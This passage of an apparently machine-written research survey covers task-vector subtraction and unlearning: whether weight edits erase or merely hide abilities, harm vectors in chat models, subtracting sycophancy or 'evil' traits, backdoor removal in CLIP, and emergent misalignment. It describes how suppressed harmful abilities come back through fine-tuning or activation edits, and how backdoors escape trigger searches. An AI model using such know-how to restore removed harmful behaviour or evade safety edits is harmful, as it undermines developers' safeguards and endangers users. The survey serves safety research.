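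Even for MNIST, accuracy doesn't show how much information is left. The model might replace each digit with its own wrong digit, such as calling every 1 a 7 and every 2 a 3. Relabeling its answers would then recover the ability completely. Or it might choose evenly among the nine wrong digits, so that each answer rules out one digit and leaves the other nine equally likely. On a balanced test, that is about 0.15 bits of information per picture, out of the 3.3 bits needed to identify a digit. The scores behind the answers could contain much more. For example, if the correct digit always had the lowest score, picking the lowest score would identify it. A table of the model's answers for each true digit would help distinguish these cases.

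A score below chance also doesn't mean that the original ability is intact. Gradient ascent reduced the mid-sized CLIP model's accuracy to 0.04% on handwritten digits and 1.20% on ImageNet. The model was useless for general purposes, yet it avoided the correct digit almost every time. Some of the information it used to do this may have come from the gradient ascent itself.

Many behaviors have no informative score below chance. A robot arm that doesn't move opens no drawers, and a language model that refuses every question gets none right, whether or not it still has the ability. To test for suppression in these cases, researchers have to try to bring the ability back.

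### Retraining an edited robot policy

Wang and colleagues ran a relearning test on task negation itself. They subtracted the drawer vector from the policy, then fine-tuned the edited policy on the drawer skill. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the unedited policy and a policy that had never learned the skill. The table gives the success rate on the drawer after different numbers of training steps, with 20 attempts per cell.

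| Policy | 0 steps | 250 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never learned the skill | 0% | 0% | 100% | 95% | 80% |
| Drawer vector subtracted | 0% | 85% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Unedited | 100% | 100% | 85% | 100% | 95% |

If the subtraction had erased the skill, the edited policy should have needed about as much training as one that never had it. After 250 training steps, the edited policy succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts and the comparison policy in none. The 95% confidence intervals are 64% to 95% and 0% to 16%, so the difference is too large to be chance in the trials.

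The choice of comparison policy weakens this conclusion. The comparison policy was the base model from which Wang and colleagues trained their single-skill copies, so it apparently lacked all ten kitchen skills, including the drawer skill. The edited policy had learned all ten and could still perform some of them. It had already learned what the kitchen looked like and how to move the arm in it. The comparison policy may even have had to learn basic arm control, because the component that produces movements starts from a fixed initial setting in each single-skill training run. Either difference could give the edited policy a head start, even if everything specific to the drawer were gone.

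The published relearning test leaves out a better comparison that the researchers could have made. They had already retrained a policy on only the other nine skills, to compare it with subtraction. Fine-tuning that policy on the drawer would have shown how much of the head start comes from general kitchen skills.

The head start was also short. The comparison policy went from no successes at 250 steps to 20 out of 20 at 500. For scale, each single-skill copy had trained for 10,000 steps. A test that first checked the policies at 500 steps would have found no meaningful difference. The experiment covers only one skill and one training run. The researchers call the result consistent with masking and do not claim to have ruled out every kind of forgetting.

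One reason the skill came back quickly may be that fine-tuning did not have to undo much of the edit. Subtracting three-quarters of the drawer vector (λ = 0.75) reduced success to zero, but subtracting half of it left success at 55%. A policy edited at λ = 0.75 would therefore need to move only a third of the way back along the vector to open the drawer in about half its attempts. A larger λ might make relearning slower, but it would also do more damage to the other skills.

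### Relearning with some of the facts held back

Fine-tuning on the lost skill can teach the skill as well as uncover it, so recovery alone doesn't show that the skill was only suppressed. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, reduced this ambiguity for factual knowledge. They applied unlearning methods other than task vector subtraction to language models, retrained the models on some of the supposedly forgotten facts, and tested them on the others. If the retrained facts don't help anyone guess the tested ones, correct answers on the test must come from knowledge the models had retained after unlearning.

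They express the result as

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after retraining

with both accuracies measured on the held-out facts. If the unlearned model scored 60% and the original 65%, the recovery rate would be 0.92. A rate of zero isn't the right benchmark for complete erasure, because guessing also earns points. With four answer options, a model that knew nothing would score about 25%, for a recovery rate of 0.38 in this example.

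For information the models had learned in pre-training, retraining brought accuracy on the held-out facts close to its original level with every unlearning method. Deeb and Roger conclude that the methods had hidden most of the information. To check whether the methods had failed only because they were also meant to preserve other knowledge, they made the unlearning strong enough to reduce accuracy on that knowledge to 25%. Retraining still recovered much of the forgotten material. A model can therefore lose the use of nearly everything it knows while the facts remain in its weights, so heavy collateral damage does not show that the facts were erased.

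This design would suit task negation, but the evidence for language models edited by subtraction is less direct. *Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning* (2024) reports that fine-tuning a language model on harmful material and subtracting the result doesn't remove all the harmful knowledge, and argues for choosing the fine-tuning more carefully. The edit was incomplete, which is a different problem from knowledge that remains in the model but that the test doesn't detect.

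Rezaei and colleagues tested subtraction on the Harry Potter books. Afterward, OLMo-2-7B recited less of the books than a model that had never trained on them, but a privacy attack could still detect that they had been in its training data. The weights therefore still held some information specific to the books. That information may not have been enough to reproduce the text, since a model can assign unusually high probability to a passage without being able to continue it.

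### Searching for inputs that bring a concept back

An ability can also return without retraining if someone finds an input that the edit failed to cover. Task negation has resisted such inputs well. Pham, Marshall and colleagues used it to remove concepts such as Van Gogh's style from the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion in *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors* (2024).

Many methods for removing a concept from an image generator train the model to respond differently to the concept's name. Pham and colleagues found that such edits often work only for inputs close to that name. One edited model no longer produced Van Gogh-like pictures when asked for them by name, but still produced them for inputs far from the name in the model's internal representation of text. To avoid tying the edit to a name, they made their task vector by fine-tuning the model on pictures of the concept with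 an empty caption.

The researchers first tested the idea on a model small enough to search thoroughly. It drew handwritten digits from a prompt of eight numbers, and they wanted to stop it from drawing zeros. They trained one version to draw other digits when asked for a zero, and subtracted a task vector for zeros from another. They then tried every prompt on a grid. With L possible values for each number, the grid contains L⁸ prompts, or 390,625 for L = 5. On a grid of that size, they found prompts that made the first version draw a zero with very high probability. The task-vector version was much less likely to draw one, even with the most successful prompt on each grid they tried.

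In Stable Diffusion, the result depended on λ. A small subtraction stopped the model from producing Van Gogh's style when asked for it by name, but an automated search for other inputs still recovered the style. A larger subtraction resisted both that search and a set of adversarial text prompts that defeated seven other removal methods. However, it also worsened performance on unrelated concepts, measured with examples such as Picasso's style, garbage trucks and Brad Pitt. Leaving some layers unedited reduced this damage.

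A step large enough to pass an ordinary test may therefore be too small to suppress the concept when someone searches hard for inputs that produce it. To choose λ, Pham and colleagues collected 100 different inputs that made the original model produce the concept, and looked for a value that suppressed it for all of them. The 95% rule for CLIP doesn't include this check.

These results are the best evidence that subtraction can do more than block particular requests, and they are consistent with the robot policy's failure on reworded instructions. If erasure means only that no prompt or trigger brings the behavior back, the strongest edits come close. But a failed search covers only the inputs it tried, and someone with the weights can also change the model itself. The tests don't measure how quickly fine-tuning would bring Van Gogh back.

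### Reading the network's internal signals

Researchers can also look for the missing knowledge in a network's activations, the numbers that its layers pass to each other. A common tool is a probe, a separate classifier that uses the activations to predict, for example, whether the input picture contains a bird. A linear probe can use only a weighted sum of the activations. The studies in this part are from 2026 and, apart from one measurement on the robot policy, concern ways of suppressing or unlearning information other than subtracting a task vector.

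In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) used a network small enough to trace each feature through. It compresses 16 input features into four numbers, then reconstructs the features from those numbers. They trained it to stop outputting one feature, B, and tested whether it could still detect B.

The network's outputs pass through a ReLU, a function that turns every negative number into zero, so it's easy to hide a signal. Suppose the score for B is 0.6 when B is present and 0 when it's absent. Adding a constant (a bias) of −1 changes these scores to −0.4 and −1, and the ReLU turns both into zero. The scores still differ just before the ReLU, and setting the bias back to 0 makes that difference visible in the output again.

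Samanta and colleagues found roughly this when they let training change only the output stage. They measured detection by the probability that an input with B gets a higher output than one without it, where 0.5 is chance. Suppression lowered this probability to 0.505, and restoring the single bias raised it to 0.815. Recovery was incomplete, since at a false-alarm rate of about 1% the network detected B in only 35.5% of the inputs containing it.

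When training could also change the part that compresses the input, restoring the bias no longer helped, and detection stayed at 0.501. A linear probe of the four compressed numbers scored 0.511, down from 0.867 before suppression. More flexible predictors could still find traces of B, so a failed probe shows only that this kind of probe couldn't find the information. Even when a probe does find the information, the network itself may have no way of using it.

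Task negation in CLIP differs from the case where one bias was enough to restore the ability. Subtraction changes CLIP's image encoder but not its classification layer, so there is no reason to expect a small repair at the output to do the same. A probe could test directly whether the encoder still separates the digits.

Making a suppressed answer reappear counts as recovery only if it reappears for the right inputs. Samanta and colleagues also tried replacing B's negative scores in the small network with their absolute values, which made the silent output active again. But it responded more strongly to inputs without B than to inputs with it, and detection fell to 0.159.

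### Comparing the edited model with a retrained one

A probe can find information about a class even in a model that never trained on it, because features learned for one class often help to recognize another. It therefore helps to know what the activations look like in a model that never trained on the forgotten data. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) trained ten such models for each comparison. They measured similarity with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two models' activations vary over the same inputs and equals 1 for a perfect match.

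In a test on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a separately retrained model's activations had an average similarity of 0.80 to those of the ten reference models on pictures of the forgotten class. The original model, trained on that class, scored 0.58. SCRUB, an unlearning method, reduced accuracy on the class to 0% and kept 99% on the others, but it scored only 0.52, so its activations were less like a retrained model's than the original model's were. Yong and colleagues report that linear probes support the same conclusion, and that the mismatch came with faster recovery in relearning tests.

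However, a mismatch with retraining is not in itself evidence of hidden knowledge. Another method, Amnesiac, scored 0.09 on the forgotten class, which may mean it scrambled the activations. Yong and colleagues also prove that two models can give identical outputs and still have different activations. For instance, doubling some of a network's internal features and halving the weights applied to them would change the activations but leave the network's knowledge unchanged.

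Wang and colleagues used the same similarity score on the edited robot policy. On inputs from the drawer task, the activations before and after subtraction had an average similarity of 0.89, and no layer fell below 0.84. They interpreted this as support for masking. But they had no baseline for the score, and pictures of the same kitchen may produce similar activations in any policy that has trained there. If the policy retrained without the drawer skill also scored about 0.89 against the unedited one, the score could not be used to tell whether the skill survived.

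### Putting the missing signal back

The most direct internal test changes the activations and checks whether the ability returns. Jang and colleagues did this with image classifiers that had unlearned one class, such as birds. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a layer's activations into many separate features, to find those most specific to the class. For each picture, they then moved the edited model's features toward the original model's values:

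new value = edited value + 10 × (original value − edited value)

The selected features matter for the class. Removing them from an unedited model lowered accuracy on the class by more than 80 points and changed accuracy on other classes by less than one point. Restoring the features raised accuracy on birds from 0% to 100% for two of the methods and from 6% to 100% for a third. The researchers conclude that these methods had only suppressed the class.

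One of their own results weakens that conclusion, because a model retrained without any bird pictures also went from 0% to at least 95.7% accuracy. Jang and colleagues attribute this to pre-training, since the retrained model started from a network that had already seen a very large image collection. That is plausible, but the test also gives the edited model part of the answer. The original model recognizes the bird in each picture, and the procedure copies an amplified version of that signal into the edited model. High accuracy afterward shows that the later layers can still use the signal, but the edited model may no longer be able to produce it. The published scores also cover only pictures of the forgotten class, so they don't rule out the kind of false recovery that Samanta and colleagues found.

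The test can miss surviving knowledge too. If an edit left the features untouched and changed only how later layers use them, the difference in the formula would be zero and the procedure would restore nothing. EU-K, which resets some of the network's layers, stayed at 0% in every test. The researchers interpret this as deletion, but it could also mean that the later layers could no longer use features that remained.

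Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, avoid much of this problem with a correction that doesn't depend on the question. They taught language models facts about the invented authors in TOFU, used training-based unlearning methods to remove the facts about 1% of those authors, and translated the questions into several languages. Unlearning in one language often didn't carry over to the others. When a Qwen model had learned the facts in English, unlearning them in English lowered its score on English questions from 93 to about 3, but unlearning them in Chinese lowered it only to about 86.

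The unlearning mostly changed the later layers, which turn the model's internal representation into words. Xiang and colleagues compared activations before and after unlearning to find a single direction of change, then reversed it while the model was running. This recovered about 50% of the unlearned knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma, without further training.

The 1% set contains 20 questions about each of two authors. One fixed direction can hardly contain the answers to 40 different questions, so most of the recovered details must have come from the edited model's own weights. The result is therefore stronger evidence of suppression than one from a test that copies in a separate signal for each picture. Finding the direction, however, required the model from before the unlearning, which someone with only the edited weights would not have.

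## Subtraction as a way to remove unsafe behavior

The GPT-2 experiment suggested that developers could make a language model safer with little compute by training a copy to misbehave, then subtracting the resulting change in weights from the original. Chat models are a harder case. Developers have already trained them to refuse harmful requests, so the unsafe behavior mostly appears when someone deliberately tries to elicit it or after further fine-tuning has weakened the refusals. Most tests of subtraction on chat models use open models with 7 or 8 billion weights, which are small by 2026 standards.

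### Harm vectors in chat models

In *Safety Arithmetic*, Hazra, Layek and colleagues (2024) made harm vectors by fine-tuning chat models on dangerous questions paired with harmful answers. They subtracted these vectors from two chat models, Llama 2 and Mistral, and from three models specialized in mathematics or code. They then gave each model five sets of harmful requests and used GPT-4 to judge the answers.

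The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers on AdvBench, one of these sets. The researchers also tried activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's activations while it runs. Here the vector is meant to push the activations toward those of safe answers.

| Version | Llama 2 | Mistral | WizardMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.8 | 61.0 | 79.6 |
| Whole harm vector subtracted | 21.7 | 63.1 | 50.8 |
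| Largest 10% of entries subtracted | 12.9 | 39.8 | 51.4 |
| Activation steering only | 14.6 | 44.2 | 79.6 |
| Largest 10% subtracted, plus steering | 6.2 | 24.2 | 37.7 |

Subtracting the whole vector made the two chat models slightly less safe in nine of ten comparisons, but subtracting only the largest 10% of its entries made them safer in all ten. The researchers didn't search for the best λ, so the whole vector might have done better at a different value. Two of the five test sets are not independent, because one supplied the training data for the harm vector and the results on another appear to have guided the choice of 10%.

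Subtracting the whole vector worked on the three specialized models. One plausible reason is that training on mathematics or code had already weakened their refusals, and training on harmful answers changes the weights in a similar direction. Subtraction would then undo some of the earlier weakening, and a chat model with its refusals intact has less of it to undo.

The full method, with steering, had small side effects. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 46.9% to 45.6% in Llama 2 and from 62.0% to 60.1% in Mistral. Llama 2 also refused fewer harmless questions (8.7%, down from 17.8%), so its better safety score doesn't come from refusing questions indiscriminately.

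In *LSSF*, Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026) used subtraction to repair refusals after fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to sort questions from Yahoo Answers by topic, which left it refusing only 4% of AdvBench requests. They made a harm vector from 500 harmful questions and answers. To find the part that mattered for safety, they recorded the original model's activations on 128 harmful requests and its refusals. They then kept only the part of the vector that changes each layer's output along the main directions in those activations. The table compares this with RESTA, an earlier method that uses the vector without this filtering. All figures are percentages.

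| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Sorting accuracy | Refusals, AdvBench | Refusals, HarmfulQA | Refusals, CATQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | 63 | 4 | 49 | 12 |
| Unfiltered vector subtracted | 25 | 33 | 86 | 62 |
| Filtered vector subtracted | 64 | 100 | 99 | 99 |

The unfiltered vector removed most of the model's sorting ability. The results were much closer on Qwen2.5-7B, where the unfiltered vector lowered sorting accuracy only from 68% to 63% and brought refusals of harmful requests to between 81% and 94%. Neither measure tests whether the repaired models also refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous.

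### Subtracting character traits

In *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* (September 2026), Perin, Boscaini and colleagues tested three traits: evil, hallucination (making things up) and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They instructed each model to show the trait, and a language model scored the answers from 0 to 100. As a control, the table also gives percent accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

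| Model and subtracted trait | Trait before | Trait after | Mathematics before | Mathematics after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, evil | 95.4 | 8.6 | 77.1 | 75.9 |
| Llama 3.1, hallucination | 97.5 | 26.0 | 77.1 | 75.6 |
| Llama 3.1, sycophancy | 92.1 | 32.3 | 77.1 | 76.7 |
| Qwen 2.5, evil | 69.9 | 24.5 | 78.5 | 79.7 |
| Qwen 2.5, hallucination | 79.9 | 33.7 | 78.5 | 76.7 |
| Qwen 2.5, sycophancy | 64.7 | 10.5 | 78.5 | 79.8 |

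These are good results for ordinary task vectors, especially since Perin and colleagues chose each vector's strength for adding the trait and then reversed the sign. But a developer would want to remove all three traits, and subtracting all three vectors from Llama cut its mathematics score from 77.1% to 32.9%. It also left the hallucination score at 44.7, worse than the 26.0 from subtracting the hallucination vector alone. Combining individually tolerable edits did much more damage to the robot policies too.

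Perin and colleagues propose a narrower vector that requires no fine-tuning. They compare a layer's average activations when the model shows the trait and when it doesn't. The difference, scaled to length 1, is a direction s in the layer's output. For a weight matrix W they then build

ΔW = s vᵀ

where v combines the input directions that W responds to, with signs chosen so that a typical input produces a push along s. Subtracting a multiple of ΔW can change the matrix's output only along s, whereas an ordinary task vector can change it along many directions. With this version, subtracting all three traits from Llama left every trait score below 2 and mathematics accuracy at 79.2%.

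The effects were much smaller on tests that the researchers hadn't built around the traits, so a trait score can fall near zero on one kind of prompt while behavior elsewhere changes only modestly. Subtracting the hallucination vector raised Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions, from 37.6% to only 39.2%. Subtracting the sycophancy vector lowered sycophancy on political questions from 83.5% to 75.3%.

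In all three studies, using a selected part of the vector or a narrower replacement worked better than subtracting the whole vector. Damirchi and colleagues found the same for toxicity when they left out what the vector shared with other fine-tuned models. Each group was testing its own improvement against plain subtraction, so the reported advantage may be too large, though every group found one.

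### Bad training data and hidden triggers

Subtraction has a better-defined target when the unwanted behavior comes from a known flaw in the training data. Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025), in *Subtract the Corruption*, trained image classifiers on data with wrong labels or hidden triggers, then tried to repair them without using that data. They corrupted a small proxy set of other images, usually 2% of the original collection, in the same way. Fine-tuning the flawed model on this set made the flaw worse, and subtracting the resulting vector reduced it.

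A CLIP model trained on CIFAR-10 with 60% of the labels wrong was 51.9% accurate on clean test images. Subtracting a task vector raised its accuracy to 91.8%, compared with 98.4% for a model trained only on the correctly labeled images. Subtracting a random vector of the same size gave 52.0%.

This is surprising because the vector can't contain the wrong labels the model memorized, since the model had not seen the proxy images before. Mozafari and colleagues found that training on wrong labels makes the model's internal groupings of images overlap. As they subtracted more of the vector, the groups separated again. The proxy set therefore seems to reproduce a general effect of bad labels rather than the individual errors.

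The method depends on pre-training. A small network trained from random weights on data with 40% of the labels wrong improved only from 60.0% to 65.8%, while clean data would have given 87.4%. Networks of the same design recovered more when they started from pre-trained weights, which fits the earlier evidence that weight disentanglement comes from pre-training.

The method also depends on guessing the flaw correctly. On Clothing1M, a collection of clothing photographs with real labeling errors, the researchers didn't know the pattern of mistakes, so they used random wrong labels for their proxy set. Accuracy rose from 66.4% to 69.3%. Fine-tuning on a small set with correct labels reached 71.6%, but someone has to provide those labels.

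Abdelraheem and colleagues used subtraction to nearly eliminate backdoors with known triggers from CLIP classifiers, and some of their vectors also worked on other models. A vector made from a model trained on ImageNet lowered the success rate of the same patch attack on a CIFAR-100 model from 99.9% to 0.02%. In a larger test, they used 500,000 image–caption pairs to plant backdoors in all of CLIP, including the text encoder. One of the attacks, BadCLIP, uses a patch optimized to survive defenses. In ViT-L/14, subtraction with 1,500 triggered examples cut BadCLIP's success rate from 99.97% to 0.14%, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 74.8% to 72.7%. After CleanCLIP, a defense that fine-tunes the model on 100,000 clean pairs, the attack still succeeded 73.6% of the time.

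However, a defender usually doesn't know the trigger, so Abdelraheem and colleagues tried to reconstruct it with DECREE, a program that searches for a small pattern that makes a model treat all pictures alike. For a simple patch attack on ViT-L/14, subtraction based on the reconstructed trigger left an attack success rate of 15.3%, compared with 0.14% when they knew the real trigger. Subtraction easily removed BadCLIP, the strongest attack in the study, when the defender had examples of it. But DECREE finds no trigger for BadCLIP, so a defender without examples could not remove it with this method.

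### Dangerous knowledge and toxic language

The kind of behavior matters as well as its source. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* compares removing dangerous knowledge with removing toxic language, using methods that retrain the model. It argues that one method doesn't suit both because models handle the two differently. A model retrieves a fact mainly while processing particular words, such as the name of the subject, and earlier studies have traced this to fairly stable locations. Toxicity signals are spread across the network and change direction from layer to layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, changing one or two layers barely affected toxicity, while changing at least three often reduced it.

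Knowledge was also hard to remove, even with a method designed for it. The paper's combined score multiplies forgetting by general ability above chance level. The method improved this score in three of the four models, but in Llama-3.1-8B the score fell from 0.29 before the edit to 0.00, probably because the model's general knowledge had fallen to the level of guessing.

Toxicity is probably the better target for task vectors. A task vector changes every layer, so it can remove toxicity even though toxicity is spread across layers. Insults about one subject also show much the same tendency as insults about another, so a vector trained on a few thousand of them can work on subjects outside its training data.

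Dangerous knowledge consists of many separate facts, so there is no reason to expect that subtracting a vector trained on some facts about pathogens will remove the others. If the model already knows the facts well, fine-tuning teaches it little and the vector may be nearly useless, as with the Harry Potter books. If the model doesn't know them, fine-tuning teaches them to the copy, so the developer creates a more dangerous model in the process.

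Harm vectors for chat models lie somewhere in between. To give a harmful answer, a model needs both the relevant information and a tendency to comply with the request. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmful answers can hardly teach a model much chemistry, but it can train the model to stop refusing. Subtracting the vector would then mainly make the model less likely to comply with harmful requests, while leaving the information in place.

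### Whether unsafe behavior has its own place in the weights

Subtraction could be precise if unsafe behavior depended on weights that little else uses. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for such weights in chat models with 8 to 32 billion weights. They collected harmful answers from versions of each model with the safeguards bypassed, and gave every weight W a score:

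score = W × ∂L/∂W

Here L is the loss on a harmful answer, so a low loss means the model readily produces that answer. The score estimates how the loss would change if a weight were set to zero. A strongly negative score indicates that the weight helps produce the answer. The researchers set these weights to zero, except those that also mattered for ordinary tasks.

The researchers set only about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights to zero, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion. Harmful answers became much rarer, even when the researchers wrote the start of the model's answer or disabled its ability to refuse. Zeroing weights identified using only requests for malware also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. Zeroing randomly chosen weights of similar size had no comparable effect.

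Harmful answers were more clearly separable from other abilities in models with safety training than in their purely pre-trained versions. In OLMo 3, whose developers published the model at every stage of training, this separation went beyond the effect of refusals only at the stage that trains the model to prefer aligned responses over misaligned ones. Safety training thus seems to make a later weight edit easier.

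These experiments set weights to zero rather than subtracting a vector, but they suggest why harm vectors work better with most of their entries removed. Most of the changes that plain subtraction makes may be unnecessary. Even the 10% of entries that Hazra and colleagues kept is at least 10,000 times the share of weights that Orgad and colleagues changed.

However, the pruned models followed instructions less well, refused too often, and turned down more harmless questions about financial advice. They could still recognize harmful requests and explain the danger, and fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers. When Orgad and colleagues applied the same procedure to factual knowledge, they couldn't separate that knowledge from the model's other abilities. It appears that the production of harmful answers has its own place in the weights, but the knowledge behind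 them does not.

Emergent misalignment is another unsafe behavior, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad advice starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for its source in Qwen2.5-14B before any such fine-tuning. The model read identical answers after a description of the speaker as either reckless or cautious. The differences in its activations gave a small set of directions, or subspace, for each of four unrelated subjects, and these subspaces overlapped strongly.

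Blocking this subspace in the activations throughout fine-tuning lowered the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%. Blocking a random subspace left it at 27.5%. When Nadaf instead stopped the weights from changing along the same directions, the share was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the restriction. The activation experiment trained more parts of the network, so the two aren't exact counterparts. Blocking the subspace in the activations also kept the model from learning the narrow bad advice at all, so it may have blocked bad advice of every kind.

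One possible reason for the difference is that a layer can produce a stronger signal without any change to its own weights. Suppose a matrix writes 2 units along the misaligned direction for each unit of some input. If fine-tuning changes earlier layers so that this input rises from 0.1 to 1, the signal rises from 0.2 to 2. Freezing part of the matrix doesn't prevent this increase, but blocking the activations does, because it stops the signal wherever it comes from.

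Nadaf also tried editing the weights after fine-tuning, by subtracting the part of the change that lay in the subspace. This part was only 0.3% of the total change, and subtracting it didn't reduce misalignment. The result is a reason for caution about narrow vectors, because directions that matter in the activations may be the wrong ones to edit in the weights. It doesn't count against task negation itself, since subtracting the whole change would restore the original model.

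Orgad and colleagues had more success when they chose individual weights by their effect on misaligned answers and set them to zero before fine-tuning. This substantially reduced emergent misalignment, and the model still learned the narrow behavior. Nadaf's result therefore means only that these directions were a poor guide, and it doesn't rule out weight edits here. Zeroing the weights behind harmful answers did not reduce emergent misalignment, so a developer can't assume that removing one unsafe behavior removes another.

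### Conditions for using it in practice

A developer can subtract a behavior only if someone can deliberately train a model to show it. This is easy for toxic comments and sycophancy, difficult for a tendency that appears only in circumstances the developer can't reproduce, and impossible for a backdoor that nobody has found. The trained behavior may also differ from the real one, as with the guessed labeling errors in Clothing1M. A model instructed to act evil doesn't necessarily use the same weights as one that misbehaves without being asked.

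The controls have to cover what users need. Perin and colleagues' comparison includes a related method that subtracts the difference between two fine-tuned models. When they used it to reduce hallucination in Llama, the MMLU score fell only from 68.3% to 64.2%, but mathematics accuracy fell from 77.1% to 0.3%. A developer who checked only MMLU might have released that model. The controls should also include tasks close to the target behavior, which for a harm vector include harmless questions about medicines, weapons or finance.

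Rare behavior is harder to test for. If an edited model gives a dangerous answer to one request in 10,000, a test with 1,000 requests will find none about 90% of the time:

0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.90

At 10 million requests a day, that model would still give about 1,000 dangerous answers. The calculation also assumes that the test requests resemble the real ones. A backdoor can go undetected through any number of ordinary tests because none of them contains the trigger. In Nadaf's experiments, one edited model again became more likely to give misaligned answers under a particular kind of prompt, so a low average score can hide a behavior that depends on context.

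### Served models and released weights

When a developer serves a model over the internet, users can send it text but can't change its weights. Suppression may then be enough if it holds up against determined prompting. The developer can also watch for failures, filter requests and replace the model when something goes wrong. Suppression is less likely to be enough if the developer lets customers fine-tune the model, since some could train the behavior back in.

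Anyone can fine-tune released weights. Fine-tuning restored most of the harmful answers in Orgad and colleagues' pruned models, although some of the new answers looked harmful but had no usable content. A robot policy also regained a subtracted skill after brief retraining. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists "Suppressed but recoverable skill" as the characteristic failure when the goal is safety or secrecy. Subtraction offers little protection against people who want to restore a dangerous ability in a released model.

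But someone who downloads a model and removes a backdoor has no reason to retrain it, and the attacker can't change that person's copy. The same is true of a company that subtracts toxicity from a model for its own customer service. Suppression can therefore be adequate for released weights when whoever holds them benefits from the edit.

Subtraction is easiest to justify as one safeguard among several. It adds no computation when the model runs, and it can be combined with methods that change something other than the weights, such as activation steering. In Hazra and colleagues' tests on Llama 2, subtracting part of the harm vector lowered unsafe answers to 65% of their original rate, and activation steering lowered them to 74%. If the two effects were independent, using both would leave 0.65 × 0.74 = 48% of the original rate, or 9.5% unsafe answers. The measured rate with both was 6.2%.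 The combination also did somewhat better than this calculation predicts on Mistral.

The combined method still left Mistral giving unsafe answers to 24% of the AdvBench requests, which would be unacceptable without another safeguard. Hazra and colleagues also built the harm vector and the steering vector from the same collection of questions, so a kind of harm missing from that collection could get past both.

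Anyone with enough harmful questions to make a harm vector could instead pair them with good answers and fine-tune the model on those. Such direct training worked better than subtraction on Clothing1M and nearly as well on GPT-2. Subtraction is most useful when good examples are expensive to produce, when the original training data are gone, or when a quick fix is needed until a better one is ready.
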